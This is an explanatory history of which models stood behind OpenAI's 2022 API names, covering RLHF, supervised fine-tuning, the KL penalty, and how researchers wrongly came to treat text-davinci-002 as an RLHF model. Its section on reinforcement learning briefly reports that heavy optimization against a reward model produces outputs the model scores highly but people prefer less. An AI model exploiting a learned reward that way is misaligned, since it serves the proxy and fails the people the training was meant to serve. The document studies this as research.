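# Which models sat behind OpenAI's API names in 2022, and what the uncertainty did to safety research

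## Background: API names, base models and two ways of training on human ratings

In 2022, text-davinci-002 was the leading instruction-following language model on OpenAI's public API. Many AI safety researchers believed that OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns to score highly with a second model that predicts what people prefer. RLHF was then the leading proposal for making language models follow human wishes, so researchers treated the model's oddities as evidence about RLHF. OpenAI later disclosed that it had used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen example answers, and had started from a different base model than the original GPT-3. The disclosure removed much of the researchers' reason for treating the oddities as evidence about RLHF.

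### What outsiders could see in 2022

Researchers outside OpenAI had no copy of the model and used it through the Playground, a web page with a text box, or through the application programming interface (API), which let a customer's program send text to OpenAI's computers and receive text back. Either way, the user picked a model by its API name, such as davinci or text-davinci-002, and paid a listed price per token. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

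A version of OpenAI's API specification from when the company called its models "engines" describes a request as a prompt, a maximum length and some settings. The reply contained sampled text, with up to 128 completions per prompt, and on request the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position, plus that of the sampled token if it was not among the five. A user could also request an engine's record, which gave its identifier, its owner and whether it was ready. The reply to a completion request also had a field for the model, which in OpenAI's example repeats the identifier that the user sent.

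The Playground could also colour each token by its probability. The pseudonymous researcher janus, then at the company Conjecture, relied on that display in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post on how text-davinci-002 concentrated probability on a few tokens.

An API name identified a service but did not show how OpenAI had trained the model that answered. Outsiders could not check, because they had no weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data or record of the training run. A commenter on janus's later correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, wrote that experiments on the GPT-3 models would be hard "because we basically have no way of telling what data it learned from", and that a scientific comparison would need new models, trained by different methods on known data.

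A study is reproducible if someone else can run it again on the same model by the same procedure and get the same result. Random sampling is a small obstacle, since a second team that draws enough completions will get roughly the same frequencies. Access to the model is a larger one. A researcher who used the API could publish the prompts, settings and sampled text, but only OpenAI could provide the model, and it could stop doing so whenever it chose.

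### Probabilities, temperature and entropy

Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these next-token probabilities, each conditional on all the tokens before it. To generate text, the software draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The API reported probabilities as logarithms because these can be added instead of multiplied. In natural logarithms, a log-probability of 0 means certainty, −0.69 means 50% and −4.6 means 1%.

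Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before a token is sampled. The software divides the model's raw scores, the logits, by the temperature T, which is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability toward the likelier tokens, and higher values shift it toward the less likely ones. At 0 the software always picks the likeliest token. OpenAI allowed values from 0 to 2.

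Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is the sum of −p · log₂(p) over the probabilities p, in bits. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all possible outcomes are equally likely. Suppose a prompt ends with "My favourite colour is" and only three tokens can follow.

| | blue | green | red | entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, T = 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.50 bits |
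| Model A, T = 0.5 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 1.25 bits |
| Model A, T = 2 | 41.4% | 29.3% | 29.3% | 1.56 bits |
| Model B, T = 1 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.16 bits |

Three equally likely colours would give 1.58 bits. A user who sampled model B a dozen times would probably see "blue" a dozen times.

Because the API returned at most five log-probabilities per position, outsiders could measure the entropy of a narrow model fairly well but that of a broad one only roughly. Where five tokens held 99% of the probability, a user could work out the entropy to within about 0.2 bits. At an open point in a story, a model might spread its probability over hundreds of tokens, so the five figures covered only a small part of it, and the user had to draw many completions and count how often each token came up.

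### Base models and supervised fine-tuning

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of its training text. The original davinci, the largest GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, is a base model. This training favours a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If "My favourite colour is" is followed by "blue" half the time, the best prediction for "blue" is 50%, and a model that predicts 98% is penalised more heavily whenever another word follows.

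A base model continues text, which is often different from doing what the text asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a set of instruction-following models called InstructGPT, a name OpenAI also used for models on its API. In one example, the prompt asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more story assignments of the same kind, while the InstructGPT model began a story about a lost and exhausted frog. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate this difference but did not select among the outputs.

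The first step away from the base model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts, called demonstrations. The contractors wrote some of the prompts themselves. Others, according to Ouyang and colleagues, were prompts that customers had typed into the Playground. The fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts. The model is then trained much as a base model is, but on predicting the demonstrations.

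OpenAI trained the model on this data for 16 passes. The model was already overfitting after the first pass, so it got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen. Yet even though this training was plain imitation, more passes made human raters like its answers better and raised its scores from the reward model, an automatic scorer fitted to human judgements.

A developer can also collect training examples by having existing models answer prompts and keeping only the answers that people rate highest. FeedME, the method OpenAI eventually said it had used for text-davinci-002, combined human-written demonstrations with model samples that raters had scored 7 out of 7. The ratings determine which model answers are included, and the new model still learns by imitating the examples.

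### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF puts human judgements to a different use. For the InstructGPT models of the paper, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to fit the reward model. This model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The fitting treats the difference between two rewards as the log odds that a person will prefer one answer to the other:

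P(a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. The reward model only roughly approximates human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose ratings were not in the training data 69.6% of the time.

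Reinforcement learning comes next, starting from the SFT model. The model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used, then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, in small steps that keep training stable. No person needs to read these answers, and the 31,000 prompts OpenAI used at this stage had no human labels.

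Left to chase the score alone, the language model would drift to whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from where it started. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the objective in its usual form, where π is the model in training and π₀ the starting model:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

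The first term is the expected reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers from the model being trained, π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π puts more probability on answers that π₀ would seldom have given. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. The paper's InstructGPT models were trained with one more term, which rewarded them for predicting ordinary pretraining text well, because RLHF alone had made models worse at several standard language tests.

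*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two purposes for the KL penalty. It keeps the model's answers close to the kind that the reward model saw in training, where its scores are meaningful. It also acts as an entropy bonus, which discourages the model from collapsing onto a single type of answer. The entropy bonus arises because −KL(π ‖ π₀) equals the entropy of π plus the average log-probability that π₀ gives to π's answers.

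How much spread survives depends on β. The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model is model A from the table, each colour is a complete answer, and the reward is 1 for "blue" and 0 for the other two. With β = 5, the probability of "blue" rises from 50% to 55%. With β = 1, it reaches 73%, and the entropy falls from 1.50 to 1.11 bits. With β = 0.2, it reaches 99.3%, and the entropy falls to 0.06 bits. The same method and human preferences can therefore produce a model that is nearly unchanged or one that almost always gives the same answer, depending on β.

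Real training only approaches this solution, and how closely it does so varies between runs. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model. So even an outsider who knew that a company had used RLHF, and knew the value of β, could not have deduced how narrow the finished model would be.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of weakening the penalty. They trained summarization models at different values of β and asked people to compare the models' summaries with human-written reference summaries. Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimization, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

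In RLHF, the model learns from answers it writes itself, so a habit that scores well turns up more often in the next round and can earn more reward. Supervised fine-tuning has no such loop because it uses a fixed set of answers. For this reason, the commenter who had doubted experiments on GPT-3 thought RLHF was more likely than supervised fine-tuning to lead a model to produce unwanted stock completions, but added that the idea needed empirical evidence.

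### Why alignment researchers cared which method it was

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. In August 2022 OpenAI published its plan for that work as *Our approach to alignment research*, which also circulated on a forum as *OpenAI's Alignment Plans*. In it, the company called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its main technique for aligning its deployed language models. Anthropic, a rival laboratory, also used RLHF and described it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

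Early results gave reason for enthusiasm about RLHF. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and training it took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning systems more capable than people, but conceded that work on current models does not directly address the problems that arise only with such systems.

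Researchers who worried about those later systems could study a public model trained with RLHF as an example. If it gave nearly the same answer every time, on subjects its trainers had probably never covered, that would suggest that optimizing against a learned reward changes a model in unintended ways, and that the effect spreads beyond the training examples. The training objective made this plausible. Next-token prediction favours a model whose probabilities are as spread out as the text, but a reward model's score does not, so in RLHF only the KL penalty helps preserve that spread.

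However, low entropy alone doesn't show that a model was trained with reinforcement learning. If 98% of the answers that raters score highest open the same way, a model that faithfully imitates those answers will also open that way 98% of the time, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The low entropy is then evidence about the choice of examples or the earlier models that wrote them.

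## 2020 to January 2022: what OpenAI said about the models behind its names

OpenAI opened its API in 2020 with four versions of GPT-3, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci in alphabetical order from weakest to strongest. That year's GPT-3 paper gave test scores for eight models, from about 124 million to 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI did not say which of the eight the four API names referred to.

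### Inferring the sizes from test scores

EleutherAI, an organization devoted to open AI research, tried to work out the models' sizes from outside the company. Using its own software, the eval harness, it ran the API models on four tests for which the GPT-3 paper reported scores, and looked for the model in the paper that each one most resembled. In LAMBADA, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. EleutherAI recorded both the share of correct words and the perplexity, which falls as the model gives the correct word more probability. In Winogrande, the model chooses between two candidates to fill a gap in a sentence. In HellaSwag, it chooses among four possible continuations of a passage, and in PIQA, between two proposed solutions to an everyday physical task. Each cell of the table gives the API model's score, then that of its closest match in the GPT-3 paper.

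| Test | ada / 350M | babbage / 1.3B | curie / 6.7B | davinci / 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA perplexity | 9.95 / 9.09 | 5.58 / 5.44 | 4.00 / 4.00 | 2.97 / 3.00 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 51.6% / 54.3% | 62.4% / 63.6% | 68.5% / 70.3% | 74.8% / 76.2% |
| Winogrande | 52.9% / 52.1% | 59.0% / 58.7% | 65.6% / 64.5% | 70.2% / 70.2% |
| HellaSwag | 43.4% / 43.6% | 54.5% / 54.7% | 68.5% / 67.4% | 78.1% / 78.9% |
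| PIQA | 70.5% / 70.2% | 75.5% / 75.1% | 77.9% / 78.0% | 80.4% / 81.0% |

Based on these figures, EleutherAI matched ada to 350 million parameters, babbage to 1.3 billion, curie to 6.7 billion and davinci to 175 billion. Each API model has five scores, and for 18 of the 20, the model EleutherAI picked has the closest score of the paper's eight models. The exceptions are curie's LAMBADA accuracy and babbage's PIQA score, which are both slightly closer to those of the 2.7-billion-parameter model (67.1% and 75.6%). Some of the matches are weak evidence, however. On Winogrande, where guessing would score 50%, ada and the paper's two smallest models all score between 52% and 53%.

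EleutherAI called the match "pretty suggestive" but not "ironclad evidence". It had expected small mismatches, partly because its versions of the tests differed slightly from OpenAI's. Those differences may be why all four API models score 1.2 to 2.7 points below their counterparts on LAMBADA accuracy. EleutherAI also thought OpenAI was probably fine-tuning the API models all the time, in which case the paper's scores and the API's would come from slightly different models.

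The inference also assumes that the model behind the API is one of the eight in the paper. Test scores measure what a model can do, not how many parameters it has, and a smaller model trained on more or better text might have scored as well as davinci. The assumption was reasonable for the four original names, since OpenAI sold them as GPT-3. It was much weaker for the instruction-following models that came next, because fine-tuning also changes the scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists HellaSwag, one of EleutherAI's four tests, among those on which RLHF had made the models worse.

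People guessed the size of those later models from their names. In *What is the model size of text-davinci-001/002/003?*, a question on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reasoned that the three newer models presumably had 175 billion parameters because the original davinci did, and asked whether this was right. The question mentions text-davinci-003, so it dates from late November 2022 at the earliest, and by then outsiders still had no better evidence of the models' size than the word "davinci" in their names.

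### davinci-instruct-beta

The first instruction-following version of GPT-3 appeared on the API as davinci-instruct-beta, but what OpenAI published in early 2022 about its training does not use that name. A footnote to OpenAI's 27 January announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), puts the first deployment of InstructGPT models in January 2021. Judging by the date and the word "beta", the footnote probably refers to davinci-instruct-beta.

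Ouyang and colleagues explain how OpenAI built these first InstructGPT models. Customers seldom sent instructions to the ordinary GPT-3 models, so OpenAI had few suitable prompts to train on and asked its contractors to write some. The contractors made up tasks of any kind, wrote instructions with several example questions and answers, and wrote prompts based on the uses that applicants had described when joining the API waiting list. OpenAI then trained the models on human demonstrations alone, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

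OpenAI told customers in a recurring Playground notice that it could use their prompts to train further models. Those prompts, capped at 200 per user, made up most of the data for the paper's RLHF models. So the models that customers were using in 2021 came before the RLHF models.

### The announcement of 27 January 2022

In the body of the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had used RLHF to make its models safer and more helpful. It described the demonstrations, rankings, reward model and PPO, and reported that its contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the full-size GPT-3. OpenAI said that "these InstructGPT models" had been "in beta on the API for more than a year" and were now the default. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* described the training simply as RLHF. It also reported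 that about half of the API's traffic had already been going through InstructGPT before the change.

The body of the announcement is inconsistent. The models that had been in beta for more than a year were the line that began in January 2021, and OpenAI had trained the first of that line on demonstrations alone. Those first models also could not have been the paper's RLHF models, because OpenAI trained the RLHF models on prompts that customers had submitted to the earlier ones. "These InstructGPT models" makes sense only as the name of a product line whose models had changed over time. A reader who took the phrase at face value would conclude that the RLHF models described two paragraphs earlier were the ones now running on the API.

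OpenAI corrected that reading in footnote B to the sentence about the default. It wrote that the deployed models were "updated versions trained using the same human feedback data", with "a similar but slightly different training method" that it would describe in a forthcoming publication. The shared data does little to identify the method, because the paper's data included both demonstrations, which suit supervised fine-tuning, and rankings, which a reward model needs. "Slightly different" could have meant PPO with a different penalty or mix of prompts, and it hardly suggests the supervised fine-tuning that OpenAI later disclosed.

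The footnote also means that the 1.3-billion-parameter result, the most striking in the announcement, came from a research model, so customers could not confirm it by comparing the models in the API.

Footnote B may not have been there on the first day. The earliest known dated quotation of it is in janus's correction of November 2022, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which gives it in full and describes it as all that OpenAI had published on how the two methods differed. An undated write-up on the news site The Internet of All Things is weak evidence that the footnote is older. The write-up presents InstructGPT as a new model and repeats the footnote's reassuring sentence about updated versions and the same data, but omits the next sentence, about a different method. If the write-up dates from the launch, as its wording suggests, at least part of the footnote was there early.

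The footnote's date matters to a later dispute over OpenAI's candour. In *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, a forum exchange from 2025, one participant accuses the company of misleading readers for ten months of 2022, while another replies that it told no explicit lie but did little, as an organization, to clear up an easy misreading. If the footnote was there from 27 January, that favours the milder view, since readers who followed the marker could find the correction. If OpenAI added it months later, the announcement stood uncorrected until then.

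The promised publication seems never to have appeared. In June 2026, OpenAI's announcement still listed it as forthcoming. The InstructGPT paper was posted as a preprint in March 2022, five weeks after the announcement, but it cannot be the publication OpenAI meant. It describes the RLHF procedure, and OpenAI's footnote distinguished the deployed models from models trained that way. Outsiders eventually got a short entry in OpenAI's documentation.

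### Three kinds of model called InstructGPT

By the spring of 2022 OpenAI was using the name InstructGPT for three kinds of model. Ouyang and colleagues introduce it in the paper for research models trained with the full RLHF procedure, and in the conference version they narrow it to those trained with PPO plus the extra term for predicting pretraining text, "unless otherwise specified". But when they explain where their prompts came from, they refer to "earlier versions of the InstructGPT models" on the Playground, which were API models trained only on demonstrations, by plain supervised fine-tuning. The announcement also uses the name for updated models on the API, which were trained by a third method that it does not describe.

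The newer API models were named text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-001. The text of the announcement mentions none of these names. The paper's models came in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, while the API had four names. If text-ada-001 was a fine-tuned ada, it had about 350 million parameters, and the paper contains no RLHF model of that size. So at least one of the deployed models was probably not from the paper, despite what the footnote said.

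The API's own records were no more informative. GPTProject's *模型* (Chinese for "models"), a user's notebook, contains a copy of the list of models that the API returned in spring 2023. The list gives the same creation date, 7 April 2022, for ada, davinci, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-001. That cannot be a release date, because customers had begun using davinci long before then. Each record also has fields for a parent model and a root model, where OpenAI could have shown which model it had fine-tuned to make each one. For text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta, the parent field is empty and the root field repeats the model's own name.

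### text-davinci-002

OpenAI released text-davinci-002 on 15 March 2022. Analytics India Magazine and *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, a post by a user who tried the new features, both give that date for the features released with the model. In its own post, OpenAI presented text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 as the latest versions of GPT-3 and of Codex, its family of models for writing code. Customers could now send the text before and after a gap, and the model would fill in the middle. Separate models, text-davinci-edit-001 and code-davinci-edit-001, revised existing text according to an instruction. The price was the same as for the previous davinci models. OpenAI did not mention the base model or the training method in the post.

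Users asked about the new model on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread under the notice *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*. One had seen in the documentation that the training data ran to June 2021, and had found that the model answered questions about events after the start of the pandemic well, while text-davinci-001 did not. This user asked whether the new model had the same 175 billion parameters. The reply on OpenAI's behalf confirmed the additional data but declined to give "the exact dataset size", although the question had been about parameters. Another user asked whether there was a paper or blog post about how OpenAI had done it, and got no answer in the thread.

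The best available clue to the origin of text-davinci-002 was that its training data ended in June 2021. In a later help page, OpenAI gave October 2019 as the end of the training data for text-curie-001, text-babbage-001 and text-ada-001. Fine-tuning on some thousands of example answers would not be expected to add twenty months of knowledge, and OpenAI had written in January that its fine-tuning could teach a model little compared with pretraining. A careful reader could therefore have suspected that OpenAI had either trained davinci further on recent text or started from a different base model, even though it still called text-davinci-002 a version of GPT-3. OpenAI disclosed later in the year that it had used a different base model.

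The timing also weakens the one published hint about the method. If OpenAI wrote footnote B in January, it described the models deployed then, and text-davinci-002 came out seven weeks later. In November, janus quoted the footnote as a description of both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. This turned out to be right in substance, because OpenAI had used the same method for both. But in the spring of 2022, readers could not tell from the footnote whether text-davinci-002 came from RLHF, the undescribed method or something else.

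The table shows what a reader could learn or reasonably infer about each group of names from the public record in spring 2022.

| API name | What a careful reader could have known | What the reader could not have known |
|---|---|---|
| ada, babbage, curie, davinci | These were GPT-3 models, and EleutherAI's scores suggested about 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters | Whether those sizes were right, and whether OpenAI had altered the models since the GPT-3 paper |
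| davinci-instruct-beta | It was probably an InstructGPT model of January 2021, which OpenAI had trained on demonstrations only | Its size, except by guessing from the name |
| text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001, text-davinci-001 | OpenAI called its default models InstructGPT and, if footnote B was already there, had trained them on the paper's feedback data by a different method | What that method was, and whether it involved any reinforcement learning |
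| text-davinci-002 | It came out on 15 March 2022, its training data ran to June 2021, and OpenAI called it a version of GPT-3 | Its base model, its size, its training method, and whether footnote B applied to it |

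## 2022: how researchers came to treat text-davinci-002 as an RLHF model

OpenAI had not published how it trained text-davinci-002, and researchers described the model in different ways in 2022. One team wrote that the training method was unknown. Two others cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper for the model and did not discuss the method. A fourth work, a forum post by janus, had RLHF in its title.

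### Four descriptions of one model

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows a model a few worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before asking a new question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the technique on five families of models in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. For the family they called GPT-3, they used four API models, from text-ada-001 to text-davinci-002. Citing Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper, they wrote that these "presumably correspond to InstructGPT models" of 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. This description comes from a June 2022 revision of the paper, which they had first posted in January, before text-davinci-002 existed.

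The citation does not support the sizes, since the InstructGPT paper has no model of 350 million parameters. The four figures are EleutherAI's estimates for the older models ada, babbage, curie and davinci. The word "presumably" therefore applied to two guesses, that the API models had the sizes of their namesakes and that they were the models in OpenAI's paper. In the results section, Wei and colleagues wrote "GPT-3 175B" without the "presumably".

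The size mattered because Wei and colleagues claimed that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models of around 100 billion parameters. Their evidence from the GPT-3 family was the difference between text-curie-001 and text-davinci-002, but OpenAI later disclosed that text-davinci-002 had a different base model, so the two differed in more than size. The claim also had support from Google's LaMDA and PaLM families, whose sizes Wei and colleagues knew because they worked at Google. Two of their five model families also turned out to overlap. They counted code-davinci-002 separately, as Codex, but OpenAI later said it had built text-davinci-002 from that model.

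Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that worked examples were not always necessary. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each question and used text-davinci-002 for most of their experiments. They called the model Instruct-GPT3, cited Ouyang and colleagues, and described it in the abstract as "an off-the-shelf 175B parameter model". In an appendix, however, they left the size of the Instruct models blank, wrote that no official information existed, and explained that they had inferred the order of the sizes from the API names. The appendix cites OpenAI's model index, so they may have added this caution after the index appeared, but they left "175B" in the abstract.

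Their main result does not depend on how OpenAI trained the model. Adding the sentence raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%, and the same model produced both figures. A second comparison does depend on it. Kojima and colleagues set the original GPT-3 models beside the Instruct models at four supposedly matching sizes, with these results when the sentence was added:

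| Supposed size | Original GPT-3 | Instruct GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 175 billion | 19.0% (davinci) | 78.7% (text-davinci-002) |

A reader who assumed the bottom row compared one model before and after RLHF would credit RLHF with a gain of about 60 points. The other rows give a small reason to doubt this, since the Instruct models there lead by at most 1.5 points. Instruction training may help only large models with this kind of problem, or text-davinci-002 may have differed from davinci in some other way. The scores are consistent with either explanation, but the label "Instruct GPT-3 (175B)" made the second hard to see.

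*Large language models are not zero-shot communicators*, by Ruis, Khan and colleagues (October 2022), gave the most careful description. They tested whether models understand implicature, in which a speaker conveys something other than the literal meaning. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves", the answer is no. For each of 600 such exchanges, they gave the model two texts that differed only in whether they said the reply meant yes or no, and counted the item as correct if the model gave the right text the higher probability.

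They sorted the models by training into base models, models fine-tuned on dialogue, models fine-tuned on standard language tasks, and models "finetuned with an unknown method". OpenAI's instruction-following models made up the last group. They explained in a footnote that the method "is unpublished and might differ from the original instructGPT". They listed text-davinci-002 as "text-davinci-002-?", with a question mark where the other names had a parameter count. For OpenAI's other models, they assumed the GPT-3 sizes based on EleutherAI's post.

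This caution limited what Ruis and colleagues could conclude. Without examples in the prompt, text-davinci-001 scored 72.3% and text-davinci-002 scored 70.6%, while no model in the other groups scored above 63.3% and people averaged 86.2%. With 30 examples, text-davinci-002 reached 80.6%. Ruis and colleagues conjectured that OpenAI's kind of instruction fine-tuning explained the lead, but wrote that they did not know the method and so could say nothing about it. They also cited evidence that reinforcement learning can lead agents to use language in this context-sensitive way. A team that believed the RLHF label could easily have combined these points and presented the scores as a success for RLHF.

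Even so, they called text-davinci-001 "InstructGPT-3-175B" throughout, although they said its training method was also unknown. Anyone who read only the tables would have seen the familiar name for that model.

Of the four works, only janus's November 2022 post on mode collapse explicitly described the model as trained with RLHF. The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF".

| Work | Description of text-davinci-002 | Training method | Hedge |
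|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-3, presumably InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | Implied by citing the InstructGPT paper | "Presumably" at first, dropped in the results |
| Kojima and colleagues | Instruct-GPT3, 175 billion parameters | Implied by citing the InstructGPT paper | On size only, in an appendix |
| Ruis and colleagues | One of the latest InstructGPT-3 models, size unknown | Unknown | On both size and method |
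| janus's post on mode collapse | InstructGPT | RLHF | None |

Four works are too few to show how common each description was, but they suggest that prompting and alignment researchers treated the model differently. Researchers who studied prompting needed only a name and a size, and they linked the API name to OpenAI's paper in passing. The training method mattered far more to someone studying alignment, and janus stated as fact that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model, which the other works had only implied by citing the paper.

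### How the belief hardened

Researchers inferred that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF because it was an InstructGPT model and OpenAI trained InstructGPT models with RLHF. The inference fails because "InstructGPT" means a line of API products in the first premise and a set of research models from a paper in the second. The paper's wording encouraged the mistake, since Ouyang and colleagues described the demonstrations, the comparisons and the PPO training, and then wrote, "We call the resulting models InstructGPT."

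Timing made text-davinci-002 easier to confuse with the models in the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI posted the paper in early March 2022 and released text-davinci-002 on 15 March without a paper of its own. Researchers are expected to cite a source for every model they use, and the InstructGPT paper was the closest one available, though it described how OpenAI had built a related model. Readers who followed the citation found a detailed description of RLHF under the name they expected.

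Researchers were also comparing more models than before, many of which had no public training record. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), from a team at Stanford, covered 30 open and closed models and 42 test scenarios. The team reported that earlier work had tested models on an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios, and that it had raised this to 96%. It also released every prompt and completion, which lets others check how a model answered, but only the developer of a closed model can disclose how it was trained.

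janus described how the belief took hold from the inside. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus could not recall exactly how "text-davinci-002 is RLHF" had become an unquestioned assumption, but offered two reasons for having been so sure.

One reason was that text-davinci-002 behaved as janus expected an RLHF model to behave. It was far more confident in particular outcomes than next-token prediction alone should make it, and reinforcement learning seemed a likely and satisfying explanation. This was a reasonable guess, but because these oddities had helped to persuade janus that OpenAI had used RLHF, they could not also serve as independent evidence of what RLHF does.

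The other reason was that nobody had objected when janus talked, over months and with dozens of people, about behaviours "due to RLHF". janus assumed that some of them were in a position to know, and later suspected that their silence had seemed like confirmation.

Silence is evidence for a claim only to the extent that listeners would have spoken up if it were false. Suppose someone is 70% confident that a model came from RLHF and mentions it to an insider, who says nothing. If the insider would have corrected a mistake nine times out of ten, and would never object to a true claim, the silence should raise that confidence to about 96%. If the insider would have corrected a mistake only one time in ten, it should rise to about 72%. The lower figure is more realistic, because an employee who knew how OpenAI had trained the model might have had to keep it confidential, or might not have thought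 the distinction worth raising. Most of the dozens of listeners probably knew no more than janus did, so their silence was not evidence.

janus called the result a "misinformation cascade" and apologized for helping to spread it. In a cascade, each person treats the apparent agreement of others as support, although everyone is relying on the same unchecked assumption. A search for "text-davinci-002 rlhf" on Twitter, janus pointed out, turned up many more people who took the claim for granted. janus also found it "truly unbelievable" that nobody on LessWrong, the forum that carried the original post, had challenged an unsupported claim in its title.

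### Did OpenAI mislead researchers?

In February 2025, participants on LessWrong argued about who was to blame. The person who started the discussion had believed that OpenAI, whatever its other faults, would generally not lie about its research, and called this "a pretty definitive case of lying". Another replied that OpenAI had never explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the same model as the paper's InstructGPT, but added that a reader who was not very careful could easily believe it was, and that OpenAI had done little to clear this up, although individual researchers had.

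The accuser replied that the mistake was more than easy to make, because many people had made it, including the accuser. The accuser asked for one example of someone who had not misread OpenAI between the January 2022 announcement and the model index, which the accuser dated to October 2022. The accusation covered only those ten months, and the accuser was less sure about the period afterward.

Ruis and colleagues, writing in October 2022, avoided the mistake of assuming that the API models came from the InstructGPT paper's method. They called the models' training method unpublished, so OpenAI's model index was either not yet public or unknown to them. They did not work out that OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning. Their paper shows that an outsider could read the record correctly, though it is only one paper, from the last month of the period.

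The scarcity of other recorded doubts doesn't prove much, because researchers who doubted that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model would often have had no reason to write about it, while those who believed it left the claim in their papers. Still, research teams at Google and the University of Tokyo made the mistake, and Wei and colleagues had noticed enough uncertainty to write "presumably". This weakens any suggestion that only careless readers went wrong.

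Several sentences in OpenAI's January announcement are true on one reading and false on another. OpenAI described the deployed models as "trained with humans in the loop", which fits supervised fine-tuning on human-written and human-rated answers as well as it fits RLHF. It also wrote that RLHF was its "core technique" for training InstructGPT models, a name it used for both the models in the paper and the ones customers were using. That was true of the models in the paper but, by OpenAI's later account, false of the deployed ones. OpenAI also called the release the first application of its alignment research to its product, which gave readers another reason to think that the research it had just described had produced the models on sale.

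Footnote B, in which OpenAI acknowledged using a "slightly different" method for the API models, counts against the charge of lying, since a company trying to deceive readers about the method would be unlikely to tell them that it differed. The footnote is a weak defence against the charge of misleading them, because the difference was large and the correction was only in a footnote. Like the implicatures that Ruis and colleagues studied, the announcement suggested more than it literally said, and although its wording could be defended, the natural reading was wrong.

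In its August 2022 alignment plan, OpenAI called RLHF its main technique for aligning its *deployed* language models. It later disclosed that it had trained both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning. The statement fits those models only if RLHF means any training that uses human ratings, but in January OpenAI had defined it more narrowly, as training against a reward model. OpenAI may have been using the looser sense in the plan, or may not have checked how the product models were trained. Either would make the statement an error rather than a lie, but the plan had no footnote to clarify it for readers.

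The milder critic's claim that the organization did little to correct the mistake is well supported. One example is the unanswered question on OpenAI's developer forum about how it made text-davinci-002. The critic's claim about individual researchers has less support for those ten months. The example offered was a tweet by Jan Leike, who had written the January announcement with Ryan Lowe, but the accuser objected that the tweet came after the index.

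## November 2022: the mode-collapse observations and their correction

janus published the mode-collapse post on 8 November 2022 under the title "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". janus left out a planned section of hypotheses and another of proposed experiments, so *Mysteries of mode collapse* consists almost entirely of observations, most of them comparisons with the base model davinci.

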